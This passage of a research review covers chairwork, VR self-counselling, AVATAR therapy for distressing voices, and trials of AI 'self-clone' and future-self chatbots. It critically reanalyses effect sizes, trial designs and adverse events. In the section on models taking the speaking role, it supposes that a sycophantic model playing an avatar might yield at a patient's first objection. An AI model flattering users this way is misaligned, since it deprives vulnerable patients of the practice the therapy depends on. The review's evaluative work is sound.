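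| Social anxiety (36) | Standard cognitive therapy | Both helped; chairwork did better on fear of being judged |
| Depression (66) | Cognitive behavioural therapy | No clear difference in depression; chairwork did better on relationship problems |
| Post-traumatic stress (95) | Prolonged exposure, in which patients recount the trauma | No clear difference in trauma symptoms; chairwork did slightly better on depression |
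| Obsessive-compulsive disorder (26) | Exposure and response prevention | No clear difference |
| Childhood abuse (45) | Similar therapy without the empty chair | No clear difference |
| Lasting anger (two trials) | Cognitive therapies | No clear difference |
| Doubts about a relationship (50) | A structured decision exercise | No clear difference overall |

Chairwork mostly beats education, support and planning, and mostly matches established therapies on the main symptom. Several of these trials were so small that they could have missed a real difference in either direction. Some of the favorable results are also weaker than they first appear. In one of the unfinished-business trials, the chairwork clients had twelve weekly 50-minute sessions while the comparison group had three two-hour classes, so the extra attention might explain part of the result.

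Three depression trials compared emotion-focused therapy with client-centred therapy, which relies on a warm and empathic relationship. In one, 79% of the emotion-focused group and 68% of the client-centred group recovered, not a significant difference. In another, the groups did not differ in depression at the end of treatment or six months later. The emotion-focused group had gained more self-esteem by the end of treatment, but the client-centred group later caught up. The best result for chairwork came from an 18-month follow-up of 43 people, in which those who'd had emotion-focused therapy relapsed less often.

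The review's discussion is more favourable than its results. It describes emotion-focused therapy as outperforming cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, but the trial that compared them found nearly identical improvements. Depression fell by an effect size, d, of 1.73 in the group with chairwork and 1.69 in the other, where d is the difference between two averages divided by a measure of how much people's scores vary. Both effects are very large, but they compare people before and after treatment, and people who start therapy when they feel terrible often improve somewhat even without it.

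The trial of relationship doubts also suggests that more emotion isn't always better. The two-chair exercise engaged people's emotions more than the decision exercise did, but it didn't resolve more of their doubts. Among people who had been unsure for over a year, the decision exercise worked better.

Emotional intensity may also affect who stays in treatment. In one trial with survivors of childhood abuse, 20% dropped out when they had to confront an imagined abuser in an empty chair, compared with 7% when they explored the same material without the chair, though the groups were so small that this is a difference of a few people. In the post-traumatic stress trial, by contrast, 14% dropped out of the chair-based therapy and 33% dropped out of prolonged exposure. The chair-based therapy stages a mock trial of a patient's belief about themselves, which may be easier to bear than retelling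 the trauma, as patients do in prolonged exposure.

Repetition seems to matter too. *Chairwork in individual psychotherapy* (Pascual-Leone and Baher, 2023) combined the results of earlier studies and found that a single session of chairwork got clients more deeply in touch with their feelings than empathic listening did (d = 0.90). A single session was no better than other methods at reducing symptoms (d = 0.02). Treatments that used chairwork repeatedly did moderately better than treatments without it (effect size 0.40).

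*Effectiveness of Emotion-Focused Therapy for Self-Criticism* (Wang, Douris and Timulak, 2026) is the newest summary of research on self-criticism. Across seven randomised trials, people who had received emotion-focused therapy or training ended up less self-critical than the comparison groups. The effect size was about 0.73, which means the average treated person was less self-critical than roughly three-quarters of the comparison groups. However, most people in those groups had received no treatment, and the summary rates five of the seven trials at high risk of bias. Four of the trials tested a two-week programme of daily exercises rather than therapy. The result is compatible with Stiegler and colleagues' finding, because an exercise can be much better than nothing without adding much to a good relationship with a therapist.

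In *Working with the inner critic in patients with depression using chairwork* (Kroener, Mahler and Sosic-Vasic, 2024), seven patients had three weekly sessions of about 90 minutes. If a patient was reluctant, the therapist first set out a chair for an "inner protector" and asked it for permission to go on. The patient then spoke as the critic and as, for example, the anxious self. Afterwards the patient stood next to the therapist, looked at the two chairs and described what had happened between them. Patients went home with a recording of the main points on their phone and a diary card for the week.

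Average depression scores fell from 39 to 28 on a 63-point scale and were at 29 a month later. A week after treatment, four of the seven patients had improved by at least 30%. Kroener and colleagues also report four at the one-month follow-up, but the individual scores they published show three. Self-criticism improved even less evenly, with three patients accounting for nearly all of the improvement at one month and the other four within a point of where they had started. The study had no control group, so it can't show how many patients would have improved anyway. It does suggest that patients can tolerate the exercise, since all seven finished it and rated it highly.

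### When a machine supplies the second voice

A self-clone takes over one of the chairs, and some programs take over several. *MIND* (2025) describes a therapeutic game in which language models play four characters (the trigger, the devil, the guide and the strategist) who interact with the player in an imagined situation. In its evaluation, the game gave a better user experience than more conventional counselling models. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether players get better at answering their own inner critic outside the game.

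How much is lost when a machine answers depends on why chairwork helps. If it helps by giving people distance from their thoughts, reading a thought on a screen might work nearly as well as changing chairs. If it helps by letting people practise a kind reply, a program that writes the reply takes away the practice. The same problem arises when the program plays the critic. Aruna heard her parents and teachers in what she said because the words came from her own memory, whereas a model without those memories would probably use typical insults.

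When clients are stuck for words, therapists often help by asking a question. Vráblová and Halamová (2025), in *Characteristics of vocal cues, facial action units, and emotions*, describe a laboratory version of the two-chair exercise in which people spoke as their inner critic for three minutes and then answered back for three. When someone got stuck, the researcher asked what words they would use to defend themselves and left them to find the words. *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (2025) reports that mental-health professionals praised a chatbot for asking questions, because clients who work something out for themselves are more likely to feel that the conclusion is theirs.

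Still, it can help to hear the words from someone else. Five of the nine people in the Voice Dialogue study said they had learned from the therapist how to be kinder to their critic. Sanjay's therapist suggested thanking the critic for what it had done in the past, then telling it "you're not serving me anymore". Sanjay said he already knew this on some level, but hearing it in those words made a difference. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts, quotes someone who wasn't used to being nice to themselves and whose therapist had recommended positive self-talk. Practising with ChatGPT worked "way better" for this person than doing it alone. Without a chatbot, people like this may have no one to practise with.

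But Sanjay knew the suggestion came from his therapist, whereas a self-clone presents its suggestions as the user's own. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) studied how people reacted when an AI rewrote their negative thoughts in a more helpful form. Many felt as if another version of themselves had written the result. One participant compared it to "seeing a very positive version of myself", and some found this motivating. But people also felt that the text no longer quite represented them.

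A designer could keep more of the exercise by having the program ask what the user needs and wait for an answer, or offer a line for the user to correct, as a double would. The program would still lack a therapist's judgement about when to slow down or stop. None of the 22 trials in the 2026 review compared clients who came up with a compassionate reply themselves with clients who heard the same reply from someone else, so nobody knows how much of the benefit depends on clients coming up with it themselves.

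## Dialogue with an avatar when a human supplies the words

A conversation with an avatar doesn't require a language model. In virtual-reality self-counselling, the user speaks for both characters, while in AVATAR therapy a therapist speaks through a face on a screen. Controlled experiments on both give some idea of what an avatar can do when a person chooses its words.

### Asking yourself for advice as Sigmund Freud

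In *Conversations between self and self as Sigmund Freud* (2015), Osimo, Pizarro and colleagues had young men discuss a personal problem with themselves in a virtual room. They first scanned each man's body. Wearing a headset and a motion-capture suit, he could look down, or into a virtual mirror, and see a likeness of himself that moved as he did. He described his problem to a counsellor who faced him from three metres away.

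The program then moved him into the counsellor's body. From there he watched his likeness repeat what he had just said, in his own voice, and answered as the counsellor. Back in his own body, he saw and heard the counsellor give that answer. When the counsellor was Freud, the program lowered the voice by two semitones so that it no longer sounded like the participant's. He could keep switching for as long as he liked. He supplied all the words, which the program recorded and replayed.

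One participant complained that his boss spoke to him rudely. Speaking as Freud, he suggested talking to the boss about it. As himself, he replied that he had already tried. As Freud again, he raised the possibility that he had done something to upset the boss. Osimo and colleagues think he may have known this all along but could say it only as the counsellor. People are already experts on their own lives, so a change of viewpoint might be enough. The researchers don't claim that a famous body adds knowledge, since becoming Einstein wouldn't teach anyone general relativity.

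Twelve men each went through the procedure twice, a week apart, with a different problem each time. The counsellor was Freud one week and a second copy of the participant the other. Mood tended to improve with either counsellor, but it improved less with the copy, which is the closest thing here to a mirror persona. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is very wide, from 0.14 to 8.02 points on the mood questionnaire. The experiment also favoured Freud, because a large picture of him hung in the laboratory and the researchers asked participants to choose a problem they would want to discuss with him.

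People tend to feel that a virtual body is their own when it moves in time with them. To test whether this feeling matters, the researchers recruited ten more men and gave them a Freud whose movements didn't match theirs. Matching movements were associated with larger gains in happiness but made no significant difference to the main mood score, although the paper's abstract reports that mood improved more when the movements matched. Men who felt more strongly that Freud's body was theirs improved more, particularly if their problem bothered them a lot, but this may be because they were more easily absorbed in virtual reality.

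All 22 participants were men, and their problems were mild because the researchers excluded any problem that a participant rated above 4 on a 10-point discomfort scale. The researchers measured mood only on the day of the session, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone's problem got better.

### The comparison with a scripted counsellor

*An experimental study of a virtual reality counselling paradigm using embodied self-dialogue* (Slater, Neyret and colleagues, 2019) compared self-counselling with counselling by a scripted Freud. Talking about a problem often helps no matter who is listening, so the comparison tested whether playing the counsellor added anything. Half of the 58 participants switched between their own virtual body and Freud's for up to five exchanges. The other half stayed in their own body while Freud asked questions and made comments from a script. A week before,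 a clinical psychologist had helped all participants put their problem into one sentence covering the situation, their reaction to it and what they would like to do instead.

Immediately after the session, the people who had advised themselves were more likely to agree that they understood their problem better and had new ideas for solving it. The difference was large, at nearly one standard deviation. A week later, 86% of them said they were doing, feeling or thinking something differently, compared with 48% of the people who had met the scripted Freud, a figure that had barely changed since before the session. In interviews, people who had advised themselves often attributed the change to seeing themselves from outside and finding their own solutions. The most common explanation in the other group was that three visits to the laboratory had made them think about the problem more.

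The people who had advised themselves were more likely to believe that something had changed, but other measures showed no clear advantage. Discomfort from the problem fell by about the same amount in both groups, and the groups didn't differ noticeably in depression, anxiety or stress.

A Freud with fixed lines is also a weak comparison, because he can't follow up on what someone has just told him. The result doesn't show how self-counselling compares with a good human counsellor, or with a language model that can respond to details. Neither experiment included a group that held the same conversation by changing chairs without a headset, so it is unknown how much virtual reality itself contributed.

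People who supply the words themselves may still be unkind to themselves. In a demonstration outside the trial, one man kept getting angrier with himself until the demonstrator advised him on how to approach the conversation. Slater and colleagues say they have no evidence on whether people could safely use the method unsupervised.

Later versions have changed the counsellor. Yamashita and Yamamoto (2024), in *Effect of virtual reality self-counseling with the intimate other avatar*, had students speak as a family member or friend, on the theory that this would make them feel warmer towards themselves. *Assessing the Clinical Efficacy of a Virtual Reality Tool* (2024) describes a version in which people with obesity play both themselves and a counsellor to discuss their goals. Zisquit, Shoa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Virtual Reality Self-Talk for Psychological Counseling*, summarise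 other work in which people with obesity became more motivated to lose weight after talking to a slimmer future self, and offenders drank less and behaved less violently after talking to their future selves. They also mention a study using stereoscopic video in which self-talk could backfire for some groups.

### Receiving your own compassion

Some self-critical people can be kind to others but struggle to be kind to themselves. *Embodying Compassion* (Falconer, Slater and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that used this difference. Self-critical participants, none of them recruited as patients, entered an adult virtual body and saw a crying child. They comforted the child with a compassionate speech they had learned beforehand, and the child gradually stopped crying. Some participants then moved into the child's body and received their own speech, while others watched the scene from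 the side. Self-compassion rose among those who became the child but didn't change significantly among those who watched.

This experiment bears on how much the benefit of an exercise like chairwork depends on people finding their own words. The participants hadn't composed the speech, but hearing it from the child's position still seems to have helped them. However, they had learned it and said it aloud to somebody in distress, while a self-clone's user only reads a supportive message. Falconer and colleagues thought that receiving compassion indirectly might help people who feel they don't deserve it. Slater and colleagues report that the technique later worked with depressed patients too.

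Neither the adult nor the child looked like the participant, so a likeness isn't necessary for this kind of effect. Slater and colleagues left it to further work to find out whether a likeness adds anything. The 2015 experiment tested a likeness only for the counsellor, not for the person receiving the advice.

### How AVATAR therapy works

Self-counselling suits people who can think of something useful to say. AVATAR therapy is for people who hear voices that others don't, usually as part of a psychotic illness such as schizophrenia. The voices are often insulting or threatening, and about a quarter of people with psychotic conditions keep hearing them despite medication. Many feel powerless against the voices, but the therapy treats their relationship with them as something that can change.

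The patient first creates an avatar with a face and voice to represent the heard voice they most want to influence. *It Felt Good to Be Able to Say That Out Loud* (2026), a study of patients' experiences, notes that the face can be non-human, such as a devil's. In the largest trial, therapists spent about 20 minutes on the avatar and accepted a match of roughly 70%, because pressing a patient for perfection could become a burden. In this report's terms, the avatar needs believability more than fidelity.

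*AVATAR therapy for auditory verbal hallucinations in people with psychosis* (Craig, Rus-Calafell and colleagues, 2018) describes sessions in which the patient faces the avatar on a monitor while the therapist watches by video from another room. Using a control panel, the therapist can speak either as themselves or as the avatar, through software that changes their voice. In the first few sessions, the avatar repeats word for word what the patient's hallucinated voice typically says. The therapist, speaking as themselves, encourages the patient to answer back, for example by refusing to put up with any more threats.

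In later sessions the avatar becomes more conciliatory. If it began by telling a patient that she was useless and everybody knew it, it might eventually admit that she has coped with a great deal and that it misjudged her. The therapist sets the pace after discussing with the patient whether the voice has changed since last week. Patients talk with the avatar for only 10 to 15 minutes of each 50-minute session. They also take home recordings to play when they hear the voice.

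Most patients believe the voice belongs to someone else, so the avatar isn't usually a self-clone. In the trial by Craig and colleagues, about a third thought they knew the person. But some patients came to attribute the voice to themselves during therapy, and their avatar ended up representing them, according to reports cited in *Virtual Reality–Assisted Therapy Compared to Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Beaudoin, Potvin and colleagues, 2026). *Reattribution of Auditory Hallucinations Throughout Avatar Therapy* (2025) is a series of case studies on such changes. For these patients, the therapist had in effect been speaking as a part of the self that the patient didn't yet recognise.

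### What the AVATAR trials have found

After a pilot with 26 patients, Craig and colleagues ran the first full-sized randomised trial. Their 150 participants had been ill for an average of 20 years and had heard distressing voices for at least the past 12 months despite treatment. Half received six sessions of AVATAR therapy, and the other half received six of supportive counselling.

*Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis* (Garety, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) reports the larger AVATAR2 trial of 345 people at four British sites. The trial compared usual care alone with usual care plus either a brief version of the therapy, with six sessions, or an extended version, with 12. The later sessions of the extended version connected the voice to the patient's life history.

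Two other groups have since tested versions in which the patient wears a headset. Smith, Vernal and colleagues (2025), in *Immersive virtual reality-assisted therapy targeting persistent auditory verbal hallucinations*, compared seven weekly sessions and two booster sessions with an enhanced form of usual care in Denmark. In Montreal, Beaudoin and colleagues compared nine sessions with nine sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. All four trials measured the severity of the voices on the same scale, which runs from 0 to 44:

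| Trial | People | Compared with | Around the end of therapy | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Craig and colleagues | 150 | Supportive counselling | 3.8 points better at 12 weeks | 1.6 points better at 24 weeks, not significant |
| Garety and colleagues, brief version | 231 | Usual care | 2.0 points better at 16 weeks | 1.6 points better at 28 weeks, not significant |
| Garety and colleagues, extended version | 229 | Usual care | 2.3 points better at 16 weeks | 1.9 points better at 28 weeks, not significant |
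| Smith and colleagues | 270 | Enhanced usual care | 2.3 points better at 12 weeks | Voices less frequent at 24 weeks |
| Beaudoin and colleagues | 136 | Cognitive behavioural therapy | No clear difference | Better at three months (d = 0.61) |

(The two rows for AVATAR2 share the same 115 people in usual care.)

The published effect sizes make these results look more different than they are. Craig and colleagues report a d of 0.8 and Smith and colleagues a d of 0.27, a threefold gap, although 3.8 points is less than twice 2.3. The value of d depends on which standard deviation the difference in points is divided by. Everyone in the trial by Craig and colleagues had severe voices at the start, so the standard deviation was only about 5 points, and dividing 3.8 by 5 gives roughly 0.8. By 12 weeks some patients had improved a lot and others hardly at all, and dividing by that larger standard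 deviation gives about 0.4. The Danish figures from Smith and colleagues imply a divisor of around 8.

The therapy's lead over counselling shrank mainly because the counselling group continued to improve. By 24 weeks, average scores had fallen by about 7 points with AVATAR therapy and 5 with counselling. The early lead may be partly due to the staff, since experienced clinicians delivered AVATAR therapy and graduate assistant psychologists delivered the counselling. Fifteen people in the counselling group never attended a session, compared with five in the AVATAR group.

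AVATAR2's main outcome was distress caused by the voices, on a scale from 0 to 20. At 16 weeks, the brief version had reduced distress by 1.05 points more than usual care, and the extended version by 1.60. By 28 weeks these differences had fallen to 0.62 and 1.06, and neither was statistically significant. The extended version made voices less frequent at both times, but only 58% of patients attended enough sessions to count as finishing it, compared with 82% for the brief version.

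*The Impact of AVATAR Therapy on Voice Hearing in Everyday Life* (2025) analyses short questionnaires that 200 of the AVATAR2 participants answered during their daily lives. The extended version reduced distress on these questionnaires at both 16 and 28 weeks but didn't change how often people heard voices, which is nearly the reverse of the interview results at 28 weeks. Participants filled in only about 40% of the questionnaires, so it isn't obvious which method to trust. The extended version probably helped, but it is less clear in what way.

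The Montreal result is the most favourable at follow-up, and it comes from the hardest comparison. The trial's comparison treatment was cognitive behavioural therapy, the standard psychological treatment for psychosis, and over half of the participants were taking clozapine, a drug that doctors generally use when others have failed. But the trial gave nine sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, and British guidelines recommend at least 16. The researchers also withdrew people whose condition was deteriorating, and generally couldn't collect later results from them.

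The four trials together suggest that the therapy makes persistent voices somewhat less severe for at least a few months. They can't show how much the avatar contributes, because none of them compared the therapy with the same dialogue without an avatar, for example with a therapist playing the voice from an empty chair.

### Adverse events

In the trial by Craig and colleagues, five people in the AVATAR group and seven in the counselling group went into hospital, and there were no recorded incidents of self-harm. An independent committee attributed none of the adverse events to either treatment.

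AVATAR2 recorded 58 serious adverse events: 14 with usual care, 14 with the brief version and 30 with the extended version. Two people in the extended group died, one by suicide, and the trial's independent committee judged both deaths unrelated to the therapy. It classed six events, in five people, as "possibly related", meaning that it couldn't rule out a connection, and five of the six were in the extended group. Therapists saw patients in this group more often and so had more chances to hear about problems, which probably explains some of the difference. Garety and colleagues also think that the work on past trauma may have caused some of the milder, temporary increases in distress.

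The Danish trial also reported six serious events that might have been related to the therapy, among 140 people assigned to it. Five were hospital admissions because the voices had got worse, and one was an episode of self-harm. In Montreal, there were two psychiatric admissions with the avatar and six with cognitive behavioural therapy, but the difference wasn't significant. People also reported less serious problems in a questionnaire on unwanted effects, which 50 people in each group answered. Twenty-five in the avatar group and 16 in the other blamed the treatment at least partly for some unpleasant symptom.

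Serious harm therefore seems uncommon, but a hostile avatar may make things worse for a few people. These rates come from patients whom researchers had screened and a trained therapist watched throughout, so we can't use them to predict what would happen to somebody alone with a program that plays their worst voice.

### What would change if a model spoke

In self-counselling, the user supplies both the problem and the answer, and the computer changes only where they seem to come from, whereas in AVATAR therapy, the patient supplies the insults and the therapist makes the avatar relent. A self-clone that plays the inner critic would need a model to do the therapist's part, including judging when to back down. If the avatar yields too soon, as a sycophantic model might well do at the first objection, the patient gets little practice at standing up to it. If it yields too late, the exercise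 may be little more than further abuse.

These trials support the claim that people can benefit from hearing their own words from another position and from arguing with a figure they know a therapist controls. None of the trials used a language model, so they aren't evidence that a model could safely take over the speaking role.

Zisquit, Slater and colleagues have added an AI model to self-counselling while still having the user play both parts. They wanted to help people who run out of advice while playing the counsellor. In their first design, the user could press a button for help from the AI, but only one of 11 people in a pilot did so. The others were so absorbed in the conversation that they forgot about it. The team then gave the AI the body of Albert Einstein, who sat with the user. The user described a problem while in a generic body of their own sex, then answered it as Barack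 or Michelle Obama. Einstein offered a suggestion if the user looked at him for one second while in the counsellor's body.

Eleven healthy students tried this version with a clinical psychologist present. More than half preferred having the AI, and they rated their wish for more sessions 8.3 out of 10 on average. But they had all tried self-counselling without the AI first, so they had already practised and had more time to think about the problem before Einstein joined in. The study is small and early, but its design is a useful alternative to a self-clone because the user can take or ignore Einstein's suggestion and has no reason to mistake it for their own thought.

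Automating AVATAR therapy would give the model a larger role. Garety and colleagues announced in 2024 that work would soon begin on AI agents to conduct the avatar's side of the dialogue, which they hoped would let patients practise between sessions. Wellcome, the charity that funded both British trials, says on its *AVATAR* page that it is supporting a version with automated dialogues in English, partly so that the people who deliver the therapy would need less training. A less experienced person would then have to notice when the model was pushing a patient too hard.

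## What trials of AI self-clones have found

In the trials described here, a language model chooses the words, or a program uses the user's voice or face, whereas in most of the avatar experiments a person chose the words. Most of these trials lasted an hour or less, and several of their main results look weaker once you check which groups the researchers compared.

### The University of British Columbia experiment

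People often stop using mental-health apps before the apps can help them much. Shirvani and colleagues tested whether a self-clone would engage people more than an ordinary supportive chatbot. They screened 1,300 people through a recruitment website, found 271 who qualified and ended up with 180 participants, whose average age was 42. Participants had to have a current mental-health concern. The researchers excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe difficulty coping, a recent change of medication or a strong objection to using AI for mental health.

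Every participant first sent at least ten messages to Andy, the self-doubting friend. The researchers then randomly assigned 60 people to each of three chatbots. The first was the counsellor Sam, who knew only the participant's name. The second was the future-self clone, based on the participant's conversation with Andy. The third was a similar clone that also had an analysis of how the participant supports other people.

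To produce this analysis, a language model sorted the participant's messages to Andy into informational support (such as advice and new ways of looking at the situation), esteem support (such as compliments and agreement), and emotional support (such as sympathy and encouragement). The model also rated how often each kind appeared early and late in the conversation. In a sample analysis, the participant often complimented and encouraged Andy throughout, but offered only a little help with reinterpreting the situation, all of it early on. The clone had instructions to support the participant in the same way. Someone who comforts friends by agreeing with them would therefore get an agreeable clone, even if they needed a different kind of support.

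During development, the clone without the analysis copied people's word choice and sentence structure more closely, but it tended to overuse kinds of support that didn't suit them. The clone with the analysis matched their support better.

Participants talked to their assigned chatbot for about nine minutes. Most discussed a single problem, though one also asked whether they still had amazing hair in the future. (The clone, which had instructions not to give details about the future, replied that their charm doesn't diminish with time.)

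Afterwards, participants rated six statements from 1 to 5, giving a total engagement score between 6 and 30. Half were about usefulness, such as whether the chatbot motivated them to improve their mental well-being, and half were about feelings, such as whether they enjoyed using it. The researchers also asked about motivation and willingness to use the chatbot in future. They didn't measure whether anyone's symptoms improved, so even much higher scores for the clones would have shown only that people liked them more. Shirvani and colleagues acknowledge that greater engagement doesn't guarantee better mental health.

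### Why the headline result is misleading

The paper's abstract reports significantly higher emotional and cognitive engagement with self-clones than with the counsellor. But on average, people who talked to a clone were slightly less engaged:

| Group | People | Average engagement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counsellor (Sam) | 60 | 23.35 |
| All clone users | 120 | 22.44 |
| Clone users who found the clone believable | 64 | 25.2 |
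| Clone users who didn't | 56 | 19.3 |

(The paper doesn't give the last figure, but it follows from the others.)

The difference between Sam and the clones as a whole isn't statistically significant. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval that runs from about 2.4 points worse with a clone to 0.5 points better. So the experiment doesn't show that clones are worse, but any average benefit is probably small.

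The reported advantage appears only when the researchers exclude the 56 people who rated their clone's believability 1 or 2 out of 5, then compare the remaining 64 with everyone who talked to Sam. They counted a rating of 3, the middle of the scale, as high believability. Even in this comparison, the clones had no significant advantage on a second engagement questionnaire (p = 0.126), on motivation (p = 0.261) or on willingness to use the chatbot (p = 0.060).

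Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but dropping participants who gave low believability ratings removes many of the least engaged people from the clone groups while leaving their counterparts in Sam's group. Participants rated believability after the conversation, when how much they had enjoyed it could affect their answer. Believability and engagement were very highly correlated, at 0.72. One of the six engagement statements, "The chatbot fits me as a person", is nearly a question about believability. People who liked AI in general also tended to report more engagement, and they may have rated believability more generously too.

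Selection alone could produce the whole reported advantage. Suppose Sam's users had rated how convincing Sam was as a counsellor, and that these ratings were as closely related to engagement as believability was for clone users. If engagement scores roughly follow a bell curve, the 53% of Sam's users who gave the highest ratings would have averaged about 25.6 for engagement, slightly more than the 25.2 for clone users who found their clone believable.

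Shirvani and colleagues call believability a mediator, meaning a step through which the clone has its effect. But there is no overall effect to explain, and Sam's users had no believability score. Shirvani and colleagues also list as a limitation that they haven't explored the causal relationship between believability and engagement.

Another possibility is that a clone helps people who believe in it and puts off people who don't, so the two effects cancel out. The chat logs make the second effect plausible. Some participants were friendly at first but became suspicious when the clone had no information about their career plans or their relationship, or when it wouldn't discuss the future. They then wrote shorter messages and avoided deeper topics. One said that if it didn't know about experiences they'd had, "it's obviously not me".

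Other participants had trouble believing in the clone because it was too kind. One understood the appeal of a wise, centred future self but found it "difficult to believe that I could be that person". If this reaction is common, an encouraging clone may have the most trouble reaching self-critical people, the group it seems best suited to help.

A better experiment would deliberately vary how believable the clones are. For example, researchers could give some participants a clone built from their own messages and others a clone built from a stranger's messages, without telling them which they had until afterwards. If the clones built from participants' own messages were both more believable and more engaging, that would be evidence that believability makes clones more engaging.

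Comments show that some people found the experience useful. One had at times been more honest with the clone than with their therapist. Another concluded, "I do give the best advice after all!" But the three groups behaved similarly. People wrote slightly longer messages to Sam (16 words on average) than to the clones (about 14). Those whose clone had the extra analysis sent an average of 12.6 messages against a minimum of 12, so most stopped almost as soon as they could.

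Ten weeks later, the researchers invited all 120 clone users to talk to the same clone again, and 66 did. Their average engagement was 21.98 the first time and 21.74 the second, and they talked longer on the second visit. This is mild evidence that people enjoy more than the novelty, although people who had disliked their clone may have been less likely to come back, and a second conversation after ten weeks may still feel fairly new. In the thesis version, Shirvani and colleagues describe the higher engagement as consistent at follow-up. But the follow-up didn't include anyone who had talked to Sam, so it can't show whether clones had an advantage at that point.

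### *Future You*

The 2024 version of *Future You* measured how people felt. It used GPT-3.5, now several generations old, to play participants at age 60. The study focused mainly on future self-continuity, or how connected a person feels to their future self. The questionnaire measures how similar people feel to their future self, how vividly they can imagine that self and how positively they regard it. People with high future self-continuity tend to save more and have better mental health, although this doesn't prove that raising it would improve either.

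The 344 participants were between 18 and 30. One group answered questions about their life and hopes, saw an aged photograph of themselves and chatted with their older self for 10 to 30 minutes. A second group chatted with a generic assistant. A third answered the life questions without a chat afterwards, and a fourth only filled in the surveys before and after. The table shows the average changes on 7-point scales:

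| Measure | Future self (73 people) | Generic chatbot (103) | Life questions only (76) | Surveys only (92) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anxiety | −0.68 | −0.12 | −0.04 | +0.21 |
| Feeling unmotivated | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.14 | +0.15 |
| Feeling overwhelmed | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Future self-continuity | +0.42 | +0.06 | +0.22 | 0.00 |
| Optimism | +0.24 | +0.26 | +0.14 | +0.09 |
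| Self-esteem | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.03 |
| Insight | +0.03 | +0.04 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

Anxiety fell significantly more with the future self than with the surveys or the life questions alone. The comparison with the generic chatbot matters most, because it measures what the future self adds to a chat with an AI. That difference in anxiety just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The generic chatbot reduced feelings of being overwhelmed about as much as the future self did, and feelings of being unmotivated nearly as much, so some of the emotional benefit may come from any pleasant chat.

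The result for future self-continuity is stronger, since talking to the simulated future self increased it more than all three alternatives did. However, people who only answered the life questions, without talking to an AI, gained about half as much. The conversation also came close to rehearsing users' answers to the later questions about how similar they felt to their future self, because the researchers had the older self use phrases such as "when I was your age" and point out similarities between its goals and the user's. The gains were in similarity and vividness, while the change in how positively people regarded their future self was not significant.

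Self-esteem, insight and optimism didn't improve significantly more than in the other groups. The researchers conclude that picturing the future may not be enough to make people pursue their goals.

The statistical test for anxiety has degrees of freedom that fit a sample of 380 people rather than 344, so either the analysis included people whom the researchers meant to exclude or the report contains an error. The future-self group was also the smallest, perhaps because its procedure was the most complicated and so had the most technical failures. If people who had trouble with the system are missing from the results, those who remained may have been a little more favourable to it.

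### Later tests of future selves

The 2025 follow-up to *Future You* is the closest to a replication, though some of the same researchers ran it. It had 92 participants aged 18 to 40 and replaced GPT-3.5 with Claude 4, a much more capable model. Participants talked for about seven to ten minutes with a future self 30 years older. One group used a text chatbot, another heard a clone of their own voice, and a third saw an animated, talking avatar made from an aged photograph. The control group talked to a chatbot with a neutral voice and face.

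Future self-continuity rose again. After adjusting for starting scores, the three future-self groups scored 0.60 to 0.76 points higher than the control group, and all three differences were significant. The voice and avatar versions weren't significantly better than text. Participants rated the text version's realism at 5.7 out of 7 and the avatar's at 5.4. The format did affect what people discussed. More than half of the messages in the text group were about careers and business, while reflections on life and the future were more common with the voice and the avatar.

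The improvement in anxiety did not replicate. The abstract states that all three versions improved emotional well-being and motivation compared with the control, but the direct comparisons found no significant differences in anxiety, motivation, hope or any other emotion. Hope rose significantly within each future-self group and not in the control group, but this doesn't show that the groups differed, because one change can be just large enough to reach significance while another, almost equal change falls just short. With only 23 people per group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, so it is weak evidence that future selves don't reduce anxiety.

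The paper also has a milder version of the same problem with believability. People who found the conversation more persuasive tended to gain more future self-continuity (r = 0.39), and the researchers conclude that how compelling a conversation feels matters more than its format. But participants rated persuasiveness after the conversation, so they might well have called it persuasive because they already felt closer to their future selves.

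The study also compared Claude 4 with three other models, and Claude 4 scored 40.8% higher than the older ChatGPT model. The researchers had each model talk to five simulated participants, and another language model scored the conversations. This may be a reasonable way to choose a model for a trial, but without human participants it can't show that better models help people more.

The study of South Korean letter-writers included a comparison group that wrote the reply without AI. According to the summary in *Future You* (2025), the AI versions were more engaging than writing unaided, and letters and chat had comparable benefits. But the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a difference.

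Neither of the *Future You* trials followed people after the session. *Future Me, a Prospection-Based Chatbot to Promote Mental Well-Being in Youth* (2025) describes two exploratory studies of a future-self chatbot that also ran on GPT-3.5. In the second, postgraduate students used the chatbot for a week and gave interviews before and after. This design is a good way to learn what people want from such a chatbot, but it can't show whether a week with the future-self chatbot helped the students more than a week with an ordinary one would have.

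*A virtual-reality based intervention on thoughts of the future self* is the protocol for a planned pilot trial that aims to reduce depression and suicidal ideation. In one exercise, participants meet themselves a week from now, during a difficult moment. This exercise adapts the virtual-reality exercise with the crying child, so the participant rather than a model would supply most of the important words. A pilot of this kind mainly tests whether a larger trial is feasible.

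### Does it help to hear your own voice?

Cloning a user's voice is one of the most obvious ways to make a program seem like them. Shirvani and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which affirmations in people's own voice activated networks involved in thinking about oneself more strongly than affirmations in someone else's. This shows that the brain treats the voice as personally relevant, but not that the affirmations work better.

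*InnerSelf* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that estimates the user's emotion from their speech, uses GPT-4 to write a supportive reply and speaks it in a clone of the user's voice. If a user says they can't ever finish things on time and will never be good at something, the system might answer, in the first person, that they occasionally struggle with deadlines and can get better.

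Dai and colleagues also cite a study in which alarms recorded in people's own voice made them more alert and more likely to complete daily tasks. But many people dislike recordings of their voice, which sound unfamiliar because people normally hear themselves partly through the bones of the skull. Dai and colleagues suggest bone-conduction headphones as a remedy. They report plans for user tests but no results, so there is no evidence yet on whether *InnerSelf* helps anyone.

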